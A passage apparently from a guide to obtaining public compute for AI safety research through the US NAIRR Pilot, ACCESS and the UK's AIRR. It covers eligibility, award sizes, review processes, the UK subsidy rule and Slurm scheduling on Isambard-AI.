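Teams can have several proposals and projects at once, so a sensible plan is to begin with a start-up project and use its results in a full request. Suppose a team runs its first job in week five, spends two weeks timing its experiments, and submits the full request in week seven. If the process takes 16 weeks, the large allocation begins in week 23. The start-up project ends in about week 18, so the team needs about five weeks of compute from another source unless the review is faster.

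Teams can ask for more time on a machine through a process similar to the original application, so they should apply well before their 12 months run out.

### Machines, API credits and paused clouds

The government-funded part of the pilot includes five machines with H100-class GPUs. The counts come from Dahan and colleagues.

| Machine | Operator | H100-class GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 |
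| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications, Illinois | 456 |
| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 |

The table lists 1,360 GPUs in total, a little over three times as many as Harvard's Kempner Institute alone can offer for large reservations. The count for Anvil AI may be slightly low, because *Investing in the Future of Research* gives 84. That document comes from ACCESS, NSF's general programme for allocating time on academic supercomputers. The pilot can't allocate every GPU in the table, because other researchers use these machines too.

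Most safety projects would fit on any of the five systems. Bridges-2 has ten machines with eight 80 GB H100s each, and one machine could fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model with adapters. Anvil AI has a petabyte of shared storage for datasets, over 100 times the 8.2 TB needed for activations in the sparse autoencoder example.

Pretraining is the exception, because the study by Tice and colleagues used 256 GPUs at a time, and only Vista and DeltaAI have that many. A run of that size would occupy 42% of Vista's GPUs or 56% of DeltaAI's. Total compute is less of a problem, since 100,000 GPU-hours is about 2% of what Vista could supply in a year. Antypas reports that the pilot made its largest computing awards with industry and the Department of Energy, and suggests that the biggest projects may need consortia.

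Older GPUs are also available and may be easier to get. Delta has 400 A100s and 400 A40s, and Jetstream-2, a government-funded cloud at Indiana University, has 360 A100s. An A100 with 80 GB can hold the same models as an H100, but runs them more slowly. Several unusual AI chips are available too, including those from Cerebras and Groq, but few safety researchers will want them because much of the open-source software for interpretability is written for ordinary GPUs.

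Companies supply the rest, and for model access Dahan and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI, Groq and SambaNova. They don't name the models, so an applicant who needs a particular model, especially a new one, should confirm that the credits cover it. The $9,000 evaluation of a closed model described earlier is smaller than the $16,000 sample request, but that request was a teaching example and isn't evidence of how much the companies award.

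The commercial clouds available in January 2026 were Microsoft Azure, Voltage Park, and IBM with its partners. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and NVIDIA's DGX Cloud were paused. NSF says that Voltage Park pledged one million H100 GPU-hours, enough to run 114 GPUs for a year or to repeat the four-model pretraining study ten times. Such a pledge runs out, and companies do not always renew their contributions at once, as the three paused clouds show.

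Some companies also work with selected teams through a separate track, Deep Partnerships, which has its own deadlines. This track has not been an obvious fit for safety research. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* describes a Microsoft offer of up to $3.5 million in Azure credits for work on drug discovery, new materials and chip design. Applications for that offer closed in September 2025.

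### The chances of an award, and its likely size

Antypas reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025, which is the closest thing to an official success rate. At most 58% of requests had been approved by then. The true rate could be higher, since reviewers had presumably not finished with the latest requests. If the totals include both research and small teaching projects, the rate could also be lower for research than for teaching. An applicant might reasonably assume a roughly even chance of approval.

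Supply was tighter in the first round. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* quotes NSF's director as saying in 2024 that 50 projects had received positive reviews but that there weren't yet enough resources for them. The pilot has grown since, and by September 2026 NSF counted more than 800 research projects. But demand has grown too, and these totals don't show how many good proposals the pilot still turns away, or how often it gives a team less than it asked for.

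There is similarly little evidence on award sizes. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* mentions 5,000 hours on Lonestar for a University of Washington project led by the Nobel laureate David Baker. CSET's early estimate of the pilot's total was about 3.3 million GPU or node hours, which is about 9,400 hours for each of the 350 projects of April 2025 if divided equally. This average is only a rough guide because real awards vary widely, the estimate mixes two units, and the pilot has since added machines. It suggests that a request for 400 or 2,600 GPU-hours would be ordinary and one for 100,000 would be unusually large.

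The pilot publishes its previous awards and the resources each project received, so a team can check what similar projects got instead of relying on these averages.

### Safety's changing place in the priorities

Safety was the main theme when the pilot began, and projects in medicine, the environment and other fields were secondary. Dillon (2024) reported in *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals* that the first call, open until 1 March 2024, was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In its instructions to applicants, the NAIRR Pilot gave examples that would fit a safety research agenda, including testing and validating AI systems, making models more interpretable, protecting them from adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail), and finding ways to assure that they follow society's values.

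That emphasis lasted only a few months. In the call that opened in May 2024, AI safety, reliability, security and privacy together made up one of 13 focus areas, alongside cancer treatment, agriculture and manufacturing. By September 2025 the list had only six areas, and the word "safety" no longer appeared. The first area covers AI methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust". The others include automation, sensitive data, simulation, open-source tools and training. The January 2026 list is the same.

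How much this matters depends on the project. An interpretability team has lost little, because the first focus area still includes interpretability. A team that tests models for deception or dangerous abilities can point to the programme's examples of suitable work, which include benchmarking models "for capabilities, security, and trust", and would be wise to use those words. A project on the long-term risk of losing control of AI may be harder to fit, and applicants would do better to describe the particular experiment than the larger concern behind it.

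The wording of the first area could also exclude much safety research, because, read literally, it covers only methods that both help science and make AI more trustworthy. Reviewers probably don't apply it so strictly, because the programme can also support projects outside the list as a second priority. Still, a safety proposal in 2026 competes with a much wider range of science than it would have in the first call.

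The direction is unlikely to reverse soon. Bruch reports that the new Operations Center fits with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. NAIRR's stated goals still include interpretability, security and trust, but these come last in a list that begins with faster discovery.

### How long NAIRR will last

NAIRR has continued through a change of administration without a law to protect it. A federal task force recommended the pilot in 2023, and President Biden launched it through an executive order. President Trump revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop in 2025 that the pilot was still running, and it has kept growing since.

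Congress could establish NAIRR in law by passing the CREATE AI Act. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reported in 2026 that two Republican and two Democratic senators had reintroduced the bill as S.4441. A companion bill, H.R.2385, is before the House of Representatives. Supporters include the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, but neither bill has become law. In September 2026, MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* still described the programme as having no permanent status. Even if the act passed, Congress would still have to fund the programme.

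Some news coverage makes NAIRR's future sound more certain. Kelley (2026) wrote in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026 and was now becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure. Both accounts are right in a sense. NSF has decided to keep NAIRR and has committed to running it for five years, but a future director or administration could change course without repealing a law.

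The commitment is for $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. It pays for the portal, user support, training and coordination. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals, the award does not cover research or buying infrastructure. The center will therefore help people find and use GPUs but will not add any.

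The supply of GPUs and other chips depends on decisions by NSF and companies. NSF funds the academic machines through separate awards, some of them short. For example, the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center received just under $1 million to keep Neocortex, a machine built on Cerebras chips, running until 31 May 2027. Companies contribute voluntarily and can stop. But NSF is also putting about $457 million into a Leadership-Class Computing Facility led by the Texas Advanced Computing Center, whose director says it will supply computing for NAIRR users. Antypas expected the facility to start operating in the 2027 financial year as the largest academic supercomputing facility. NSF's planned regional hubs may add more computing.

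NAIRR looks dependable enough for a project that will finish within a year. The main risk is a late or reduced award, which is much more likely than the whole programme suddenly ending. A group with a five-year research agenda is in a weaker position because it can't know which machines will still be running, which companies will still be giving credits, or what the focus areas will be in 2029.

### ACCESS as a second route

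ACCESS also gives researchers free time on NSF-funded supercomputers, including some that belong to the NAIRR Pilot. Applicants don't need an existing grant. It has four levels, which ACCESS (2026) describes as follows:

| Level | Intended use | Written request |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Getting started, testing machines, small courses | Abstract |
| Discover | Modest research projects, large classes | One page |
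| Accelerate | Medium-sized projects by experienced researchers | Three pages |
| Maximize | The largest projects | Ten pages |

At the first two levels, the machines' operators only check that the request is suitable. Larger requests also go to a review panel. ACCESS approves most requests in under 24 hours, surely because so many are small. After approval, a team still has to get its accounts set up.

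This may be the best place for a small safety project to begin. The adapter sweep would probably need only an abstract or a single page, and the team wouldn't have to show that it fits NAIRR's focus areas. If approval came in a day, the team could start work weeks before even a start-up project at NAIRR cleared review. The sparse autoencoder project might also fit at one of the lower levels. Pretraining four models would need one of the larger requests, with a panel review and perhaps ten pages of justification.

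Independent researchers can't use ACCESS. ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) requires the lead researcher to belong to a US-based institution and every user to have an email address from the institution they name. ACCESS may be more useful to an international team, because only the lead researcher needs a US affiliation. A colleague at a British university could perhaps use the allocation, whereas the NAIRR rules exclude anyone who doesn't work through a US organisation. Each machine's operator may still set tighter limits.

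ACCESS coordinates conventional supercomputers, so it does not replace the commercial side of NAIRR either. A team that needs credits for Claude or GPT has to apply to NAIRR or find the money elsewhere.

The future of ACCESS is less settled than NAIRR's. ACCESS began in 2022, and its plan for the fifth year includes preparations for transition and closeout, so the current award seems likely to end in 2027. NSF may well fund a successor, as it did when ACCESS replaced an earlier programme, XSEDE, and the supercomputers are funded separately. But a team that wants compute beyond the middle of 2027 should ask the operator of its chosen machine what will happen to unused time.

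## Applying for UK public compute

AIRR gives successful teams only GPU time, with no money for staff or credits for closed models, so the $9,000 closed-model evaluation described earlier would still need a donor. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, runs most of the application process with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

Researchers can apply through four routes. Two of them, Gateway and Rapid Access, accept applications at any time, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The latest rounds of the other two have closed.

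| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours | Time to use them | Wait for access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Universities, charities, non-profits, businesses | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | About a month | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized businesses | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Two weeks at most | Open |
| AI Open Access | Researchers with large projects | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Over five weeks from the deadline | Closed 17 July 2026 |
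| Sovereign AI | Selected start-ups | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | First round closed |

### The two open routes

Most safety researchers should start with Gateway. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes it as a route for people new to AI supercomputers, or for those who want to test code and time their runs before a larger application. UKRI allocates hours every fortnight and estimates that teams get access about a month after applying. In November 2025 it was aiming for two months at most. A month is about as quick as a NAIRR start-up project and much quicker than a full NAIRR request.

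The three months begin with the award, and the team can't postpone them. Applicants may name a preferred start date up to a month after they apply, but UKRI doesn't guarantee it and grants extensions only in exceptional circumstances. Code and data should therefore be ready before the team applies. A team that spends the first month fixing software would have to run about seven GPUs continuously for the other two to use all 10,000 GPU hours.

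A team that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask once for 50% more, if enough of the three months remains. That raises the maximum to 15,000 GPU-hours, which is still too little to pretrain one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. Researchers can apply as often as they like, provided each application stands on its own. A group could run a longer programme as a series of Gateway projects, but it would have to plan for gaps between them.

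Small firms get better terms under Rapid Access. UKRI offers 20,000 GPU-hours, reviews applications weekly and aims to give access within two weeks. The route is for UK-registered businesses developing an AI product they haven't yet launched, and it doesn't cover fundamental research. A start-up building a tool to monitor AI agents could use it, but a charity probably couldn't, because even with the Companies House number the rules require, it would have to show that it is a business with a product in development.

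Applicants to either route choose between Isambard-AI and Zenith on the form. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced £36 million to increase AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold by the spring (*Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026), and on 15 October UKRI replaced Dawn, the earlier Cambridge machine, with Zenith in its calls. Zenith uses AMD chips and Isambard-AI uses NVIDIA's, so a team should check which chips its software supports before choosing.

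### Larger awards

*AI open access call* offered far more, between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. Applications closed on 17 July 2026, and the first projects could start 38 days later, on 24 August. That is quick for awards of this size, but only teams that were ready to apply while the call was open could benefit.

The UK government's AIRR page lists only Gateway and Rapid Access, with no successor to Open Access. Another large call seems likely because there have already been several. *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered awards of 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours. It was billed as the first in a series and closed on 21 December 2025. The Innovator route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours and closed on 16 January 2026.

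These dates follow no regular pattern that a team could plan around. A group ready to apply the day after Innovator closed would have had to wait a little over seven months, until 24 August, to start under Open Access.

Doing a Gateway project now could help anyone who wants a large award next year. UKRI expected Innovator applicants to have already used Gateway or Rapid Access. If they hadn't, it treated their first month as a trial and held back the full award until they had shown their work could scale, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours. Open Access had no trial, but its assessors scored applicants on their previous use of GPUs.

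Another option for start-ups is Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that also allocates AIRR time. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* limits this compute time to "a small number of strategically significant AI companies" with substantial AI research in the UK. The listed focus areas include "trust & assurance", which is closer to safety than anything in the Open Access priorities. The fund hasn't said how many hours a company gets or when it will open another round.

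### Where non-profits and independent researchers stand

A safety charity can apply to Gateway in its own name. UKRI's November 2025 guidance gives the full list of eligible organisations:

- UK-registered businesses of any size with a Companies House number;
- charities;
- not-for-profit organisations;
- research organisations that UKRI can fund, meaning higher education providers, research institutes, NHS bodies, public sector research establishments, independent research organisations and Catapult centres (a network of technology centres).

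However, the same guidance allows only research organisations to do fundamental research. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* repeated this restriction in June 2026. UKRI's October notice lists fundamental research among the permitted activities without mentioning the restriction, but a non-profit would be unwise to assume it no longer applies.

Subsidy rules define fundamental research as work to gain new knowledge with no direct commercial use in view. Industrial research seeks knowledge for new or better products, processes or services, and a feasibility study assesses whether a project is worth attempting. Much interpretability research could fit more than one category. Studying how a language model represents deception sounds fundamental, while testing whether those representations could be used to build a reliable lie detector sounds more like a feasibility study or industrial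 research, even if the experiments are nearly the same. A non-profit that genuinely has a practical tool in mind should describe the project in those terms.

A safety group that wants to do fundamental research can try to become a recognised independent research organisation. In its eligibility rules, UKRI (2022) asked for an existing in-house capacity for research that "materially extends and enhances the UK research base", and an ability to lead research programmes independently. Under UKRI's *Organisational eligibility*, recognised organisations can also apply for any UKRI funding whose criteria they meet. UKRI's *Organisation eligibility* records that one specialist charity, the Wildfowl and Wetlands Trust, joined the list of recognised organisations in November 2026. A two-year-old safety group with a handful of staff would probably find it hard to show the same depth, and could start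 sooner by joining a university-led project.

Independent researchers are worse off. Although UKRI describes Gateway as open to "academia, commercial and individual research", someone living on a personal grant from a charity can't apply alone. The project lead must have a contract with an eligible organisation, and the contract must last longer than the project. Team members also need official organisational email addresses, and UKRI rules out Gmail.

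Independent researchers could set up a company, since UKRI accepts businesses of any size. The company would need to give its founder a contract. It would also have to satisfy the subsidy rule described below, which is awkward for a company with almost no costs. Joining a project at a charity or university is simpler, as it is in the United States.

Who can lead a university application depends on the route. Gateway accepts research software engineers on the same terms as other researchers and doesn't set a minimum rank. Open Access required the leader of an academic project to be a lecturer or equivalent, which ruled out most postdocs. Many PhD students have no employment contract, so their supervisor may have to lead even a Gateway application.

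All AIRR projects must also take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. That makes AIRR a poor fallback for a safety group abroad, unless the group has a British collaborator who will actually run the project.

### The subsidy rule

Free compute for a business or non-profit can count as a state subsidy, and UKRI limits how much of a project that subsidy can cover. Academic organisations are exempt, but the rule applies to businesses and to other non-academic organisations doing feasibility studies, industrial research or experimental development.

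The limit is a percentage of the project's total eligible costs, and the compute itself counts towards the total. If the compute is worth C and the limit is s, the organisation must have other eligible costs of at least:

other costs = C × (1 − s) ÷ s

For a feasibility study or industrial research by a small organisation, the compute award can cover at most 70% of the project's cost. To receive compute worth £20,000, the organisation therefore needs a project costing at least £28,571 (£20,000 ÷ 0.7) and has to find the other £8,571. The maximum share is lower for larger organisations and for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product.

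| Size of organisation | Feasibility or industrial research: limit | Other costs needed | Experimental development: limit | Other costs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | 70% | £8,571 | 45% | £24,444 |
| Medium | 60% | £13,333 | 35% | £37,143 |
| Large | 50% | £20,000 | 25% | £60,000 |

The £20,000 in this example is the value of a full Gateway award at an assumed £2 per GPU-hour. A team should ask UKRI what value it puts on the hours before doing this calculation. At the assumed price, the sparse autoencoder project would use £5,200 of compute and need about £2,200 of other costs.

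This shouldn't be much of an obstacle for most non-profits if UKRI counts researchers' pay, as funders of this kind of work usually do. A researcher on £50,000 a year costs £8,571 in about two months. UKRI also says it would welcome spending on software development and on AI training for staff. People who work unpaid would find the rule harder to meet. A one-person company whose only other cost is £3,000 could accept no more than £7,000 of compute for industrial research, or 3,500 GPU-hours at £2 each.

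It is unclear whether a charitable grant can pay the rest. UKRI requires the balance to be "funded by your organisation" and doesn't mention grants. The natural reading is that a charity can spend donations on its share, because the money belongs to the charity once received. Private donations also aren't state subsidies, which the rule exists to limit. But a grant from another government body might count against the limit, and applicants have to declare their subsidy history. A team that depends on either kind of grant should get UKRI's answer in writing.

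If donations do count, the rule costs a donor little. Suppose a charity planned to give a non-profit £20,000 for compute and £10,000 for a researcher's time. AIRR could supply the compute, the £10,000 would more than cover the required £8,571, and the donor would save £20,000. But if the donor withdrew altogether because the compute was free, the non-profit could no longer accept all the compute.

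### Forms, reviewers and lotteries

The application is short. According to UKRI's *AIRR Portal*, applicants enter a title, the project's length and a publishable summary of up to 1,000 characters. They then choose a machine and upload two documents, one about the organisation and its costs and one with answers to the assessment questions. Only the answers are scored. UKRI will reject a Gateway application that contains a link to an outside website, so a team has to explain the relevant parts of its earlier papers in the text instead of linking to them.

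One member of the UKRI and BIST team gives each Gateway application a light review. The reviewer checks whether the application fits AIRR's scope, explains what is new about its use of AI, makes its outputs and their benefits clear, and supports the government's industrial strategy, missions or other priorities.

The reviewer's answers put the application in one of three tiers. The top tier gets hours first. If there aren't enough hours for every application in that tier, UKRI uses partial randomisation, in effect a lottery. Teams that have never used AIRR have priority. Any remaining hours may go to the middle tier, again partly by lottery.

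Suppose 30 applications reach the top tier in a fortnight with 20 awards available. If 12 come from new users and UKRI gives those absolute priority, the other 18 compete for eight awards and have a 44% chance each. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a team that has used Gateway before shouldn't count on getting it again. UKRI doesn't carry unsuccessful applications over to the next fortnight, and a team that wins on its second attempt might wait about two months in total.

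Rapid Access has simpler criteria. Reviewers check that the project is in scope, that AIRR would add value and that nobody has raised concerns about compliance. UKRI doesn't mention a lottery for this route.

Open Access used distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Each applicant received up to five proposals to score and comment on, and anyone who missed the review deadline had their own proposal rejected. UKRI split the applicants into pools, each with a separate share of the budget, so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking a rival down. After that, the three tiers and the partial lottery worked much as they do for Gateway.

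This is a sensible way to find reviewers quickly, because every applicant also reviews. But the other applicants may know little about safety research. In a call focused on fusion, medicine and materials, a proposal about deceptive language models may well go to five people who have never worked on the subject. Some may also be competitors. Applicants should write for a scientist from another field and leave out anything that would be harmful to circulate.

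There is a reasonable case for the lotteries. Reviewers can usually tell a good proposal from a bad one, but their scores are a weak guide to which of two good proposals is better, and a draw at least doesn't favour well-known institutions. UKRI describes expert assessment as the "mainstay" of the process and enters only highly competitive Open Access applications in the draw. But a team deciding where to run its experiments still faces the risk that even an excellent application will fail by chance.

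### An interpretability proposal on each route

Suppose a small London non-profit wants to run the 2,600 GPU-hour sparse autoencoder project from earlier, to test whether features inside an open-weight model can be used to warn users about deceptive answers.

Gateway suits the project well. UKRI's examples of suitable topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks and "can provide clear explanations for their decisions", which is close to robustness and interpretability research. The project is also well within the size limit, and its outputs (trained autoencoders, evaluation results and a paper) are easy to state.

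The weakest part of the application would be its link to government priorities. UKRI lists six missions, including economic growth and an NHS fit for the future, and eight industrial sectors, including defence, financial services, and digital and technologies, but AI safety is not among them. The team could reasonably argue that banks and hospitals can't rely on AI systems that might deceive them, and that a detector would help British firms adopt AI. It would do better to make one such argument in detail than to mention every mission. Because the team isn't a recognised research organisation, it should also present the work as a feasibility study or industrial research, and set out the costs for the subsidy rule.

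The same team could use Rapid Access only if it were a company. A start-up that planned to sell the detector would meet the criteria easily and might be running jobs within two weeks, with more hours than it needed.

Under Open Access, the project would have failed on size alone, because the minimum award was about 19 times the 2,600 hours it needs. The larger study of four pretrained models, at 100,000 GPU-hours, would have fitted the limits. It would then have faced four criteria:

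- fit with a priority area, and credible results;
- ambition, novelty, or an opportunity that would be impossible without AIRR;
- previous use of GPUs, and evidence that progress depends on more compute;
- attention to ethics and responsible research.

The pretraining study looks strong on everything except fit with the priority areas, which were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. AI for scientific discovery was the best fit, because it included "novel algorithms and software tools" and covered work that had previously come under the Innovator route. A team could have proposed to test its safety training on models that help scientists, or to interpret a model used in biology. Both projects are worthwhile, but a team that switched to one of them to win compute would be giving up its original research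 question.

Innovator would have suited the pretraining study better. Its criteria were whether a project could advance AI research and help build the AI research community, not whether it served a particular science, and its range of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours would have covered the study. But Innovator has closed and its remit has been folded into Open Access, so a British safety team with a project of this size currently has no obvious route to public compute. The team couldn't combine several Gateway awards, because each application has to be standalone and training one model takes more hours than a single award provides.

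A start-up could apply to Sovereign AI when it reopens. "Trust & assurance" covers the subject, but the fund also looks for strategic relevance to the UK, a route to growth, technical quality and a "material compute requirement". The autoencoder project would not meet the compute requirement because it needs only a few thousand GPU-hours, well within what Gateway offers.

### How safety moved from the machine's purpose to AISI

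AI safety was one of the reasons for building Isambard-AI. According to the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, the grant that paid for it, which began in October 2023, was to enable "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", along with research by universities, non-profit research organisations and public bodies. The schedule named one public body, the government's AI taskforce, which soon became AISI.

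The public calls have since changed direction. In June 2025, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave researchers one week to propose short projects on Isambard-AI in fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials or defence. Only universities and public research organisations could apply, so safety charities were ineligible whatever their topic. The November 2025 call admitted charities but limited the subjects to science, as Open Access did the following summer.

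The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) still provides for AI safety, but mainly through AISI. It divides AIRR's capacity between general use, research on scientific priorities, and dedicated tracks for AISI and Sovereign AI. It guarantees AISI enough compute for its own work, which includes evaluating powerful models, attacking them to find weaknesses and analysing the risks they pose. AISI decides how to use its share. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the roadmap but wanted more detail about how the new allocation system would work.

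AISI's guaranteed access is good for safety research in Britain as a whole, since AISI has a large technical staff and no longer has to compete with drug discovery projects for GPUs. It does much less for outside teams, who benefit only if AISI chooses to work with them or fund them, and every hour reserved for AISI is unavailable through Gateway and the large calls. A funder who counts AISI's access as compute for the whole field would overestimate how much donor money AIRR can replace.

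This arrangement has a reasonable defence. The government says in its roadmap that it favours "big bets over small wins" and intends to avoid spreading capacity thinly. If it wants safety research at scale, equipping one expert body may be more efficient than judging dozens of small proposals. The argument is weaker for research that AISI has no reason to do, or that might embarrass the government. A field that relies on one public institution for compute will also tend to study what that institution finds interesting.

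### Political promises and actual capacity

AIRR's funding has been unsteady. The press reported in August 2024 that the new Labour government had shelved about £500 million that its Conservative predecessor had planned for AIRR. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes long arguments between the parties over whether a separate supercomputer in Edinburgh had ever been funded.

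By June 2025, the prime minister had committed £1 billion to expand the UK's public AI compute twentyfold within five years. The roadmap made this a target for AIRR, which is to grow from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second. The roadmap projects that annual investment will rise gradually to more than £300 million in 2029, which means much of the new capacity may arrive late in the decade.

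Isambard-AI looks secure for longer than most of the machines in the NAIRR Pilot, because its grant runs until December 2029, with an option to extend it for a year. But it was late. Under the grant, the machine was due to be working by the end of September 2024, and although some researchers had early access, it didn't formally launch until July 2025. It is therefore risky for a team to plan an experiment around a promised expansion before UKRI is accepting applications for it.

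Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if they all ran without a break (5,448 × 8,760 hours). Open Access had a budget of 8 million, roughly a sixth of that. The real share is somewhat higher, because no supercomputer runs at full capacity all year. Eight million GPU-hours would cover 80 studies the size of the four-model pretraining project, but only five awards at the maximum of 1.4 million.

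The rest is shared between the smaller routes, AISI, Sovereign AI and the machine's other users. There seems to have been enough compute so far. Salmon reports that a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics found that AIRR met its users' demand during its first phase. Researchers at 43 UK universities ran 414 projects, and the vast majority of users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. Applicants who gave up or were rejected might be less positive.

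The evaluation also warned that capacity was starting to look like a constraint on demand as more hours were allocated, especially through Sovereign AI. The Gateway lottery therefore matters more than it did when hours were plentiful. Another consultancy, Technopolis, expects demand for AI compute to grow from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of the UK's demand for advanced compute. If both estimates refer to the UK, they are hard to reconcile, because 15% of 33 billion is about 100 times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The forecast that demand will grow is more believable than the totals.

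Even a team with a large award may not be able to use it when it wants to. Under both Innovator and Open Access, the government reserved the right to pause a project's access to make room for high-priority work or "urgent national requirements". It promised as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. The roadmap gives public health threats and security scenarios as examples of urgent needs. Open Access projects also have usage quotas, which spread their hours over the life of the award.

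A pause of a few weeks would do little harm to a pretraining run that saves its progress regularly, if the team has no fixed deadline. It would do more harm to researchers who need final results for a conference, or whose contracts end with the project. They would be wise to finish the essential runs early in the award, and to ask their donor in advance whether it would pay for a short period of cloud time if the government needed the machine.

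## Running safety experiments on a shared supercomputer

Award holders must complete a few administrative steps before running their first job, and delays at this stage use up part of the award. On Isambard-AI, the project leader must accept an emailed invitation before it expires and then invite everyone else. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that each invitation must go to the exact address that the person's institution has registered with the login service, not an alias for the same mailbox.

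The portal shows awards in node-hours. Each node (one machine in the cluster) has four GPUs, so an award of 10,000 GPU-hours appears as 2,500 node-hours, and new users often think they have received only a quarter of their award.

Accounts also depend on employment or study. The access terms are an agreement between the University of Bristol and the user's institution, which accepts liability for what the user does. Anyone who leaves the institution loses their account, even mid-experiment, unless the institution grants them visiting or honorary status. This could easily affect a safety team that includes a graduating student or someone on a short fellowship.

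Complying with data rules is mostly the project leader's responsibility. Every project has a public directory that all users of the machine can read, and the leader is legally responsible if shared files breach privacy or licensing rules. A team that trains a deliberately misaligned model should keep the model's weights out of that directory.

### Getting the institution's permission

A researcher may also need their own institution's permission to use what a programme has awarded. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) calls the gap between receiving an award and being authorised to use it the "authorization gap". She examined the public terms of academic access programmes, then followed one award at a US university.

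Lavinda began with 15 programmes as they appeared on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met her criteria, such as accepting applications and naming academic or non-profit researchers as eligible. Six came from AI companies, three from universities or a consortium, and one was the NAIRR Pilot. Two model-assisted passes coded each programme on ten points, without access to each other's answers.

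She expected to find many hidden institutional requirements, but both passes found only three. Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply, but six didn't state how long access lasted, and seven reported nothing about use or results. In eight or nine programmes, depending on the pass, the terms didn't clearly show that a researcher who received an award could use it as intended without further action by their institution.

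That last result is weak because it combines confirmed obstacles with possible and unclear ones, and because the two passes gave the same answer for only five programmes. "Not stated" means only that the information was missing from the pages Lavinda saved. For example, her coding lists the NAIRR Pilot's duration as not stated, although its awards run for twelve months.

The case Lavinda followed was her own. A company had awarded her a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team, and her university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring AI products, even free ones. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted data. The system issued a ticket, but 18 days later she had received no substantive answer, and she says the university still hadn't replied when she published the paper.

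This is only one case. Lavinda chose it because she was involved in it, and she supplied the date of the request herself. It also concerned a subscription to a company's model. A supercomputer award may be easier to approve, since universities have long dealt with shared research machines, or harder if the institution has never accepted liability for one. The case is closer to the API credits that companies supply through NAIRR, which could fall under the same kind of university policy.

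It is sensible to ask the institution about approving the award while the application is under review, because an 18-day wait would use up a fifth of a three-month Gateway project. At a five-person non-profit, the director may be able to approve it the same day.

### How the scheduler ranks jobs

A job is a request to run a program on a set number of GPUs, with a time limit. On most shared machines, users submit jobs to a batch queue, and a scheduler decides which to start as processors become free. Isambard-AI uses Slurm, a common scheduler.

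Slurm can simply start jobs in order of arrival, but Purdue RCAC's *Job priority and scheduling* (2025) says that few systems use this mode. Most give each job a score and recalculate it as the job waits. Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Compute*, write the main terms as a weighted sum:

priority = w₁ × age + w₂ × fair share + w₃ × service class + w₄ × size + w₅ × partition

Age is how long the job has waited. Fair share falls when a user or project has recently used a lot of the machine, and recovers with time. The service class can favour certain kinds of user. Size reflects how many resources the job requests, and a partition is a section of the machine with its own rules. Administrators set the weights (w₁ to w₅).

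A job's priority can depend more on how much its user has already used the cluster than on how long the job has waited. Empire AI, a shared academic cluster in New York, gives fair share, which reflects past use, a weight of 50,000, compared with 10,000 for waiting time and 5,000 for job size. The scheduler, Slurm, normally scales each factor to between 0 and 1 before applying its weight. A new job from a light user with a fair-share value of 0.8 therefore starts with 40,000 points. A heavy user with a value of 0.2 gets 10,000 points for fair share and at most another 10,000 for waiting. If the jobs are the same size, the light user's job goes first however long the other has waited. Other machines use different weights, so a team planning a large experiment close to a deadline should ask how its own machine is set up.

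Small jobs can also start sooner through backfilling. Suppose the job at the front of the queue needs 64 nodes, which won't all be free until 15:00. If some of those nodes are idle at 11:00, the scheduler can run other jobs on them, as long as their requested time ends by 15:00. A fine-tune that requests one GPU for three hours can start immediately, but the same fine-tune with a 24-hour request can't, even if it would finish in two hours.

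Researchers often request too much time all the same, because Slurm usually stops a job that reaches its limit.

### Time limits, checkpoints and budgets

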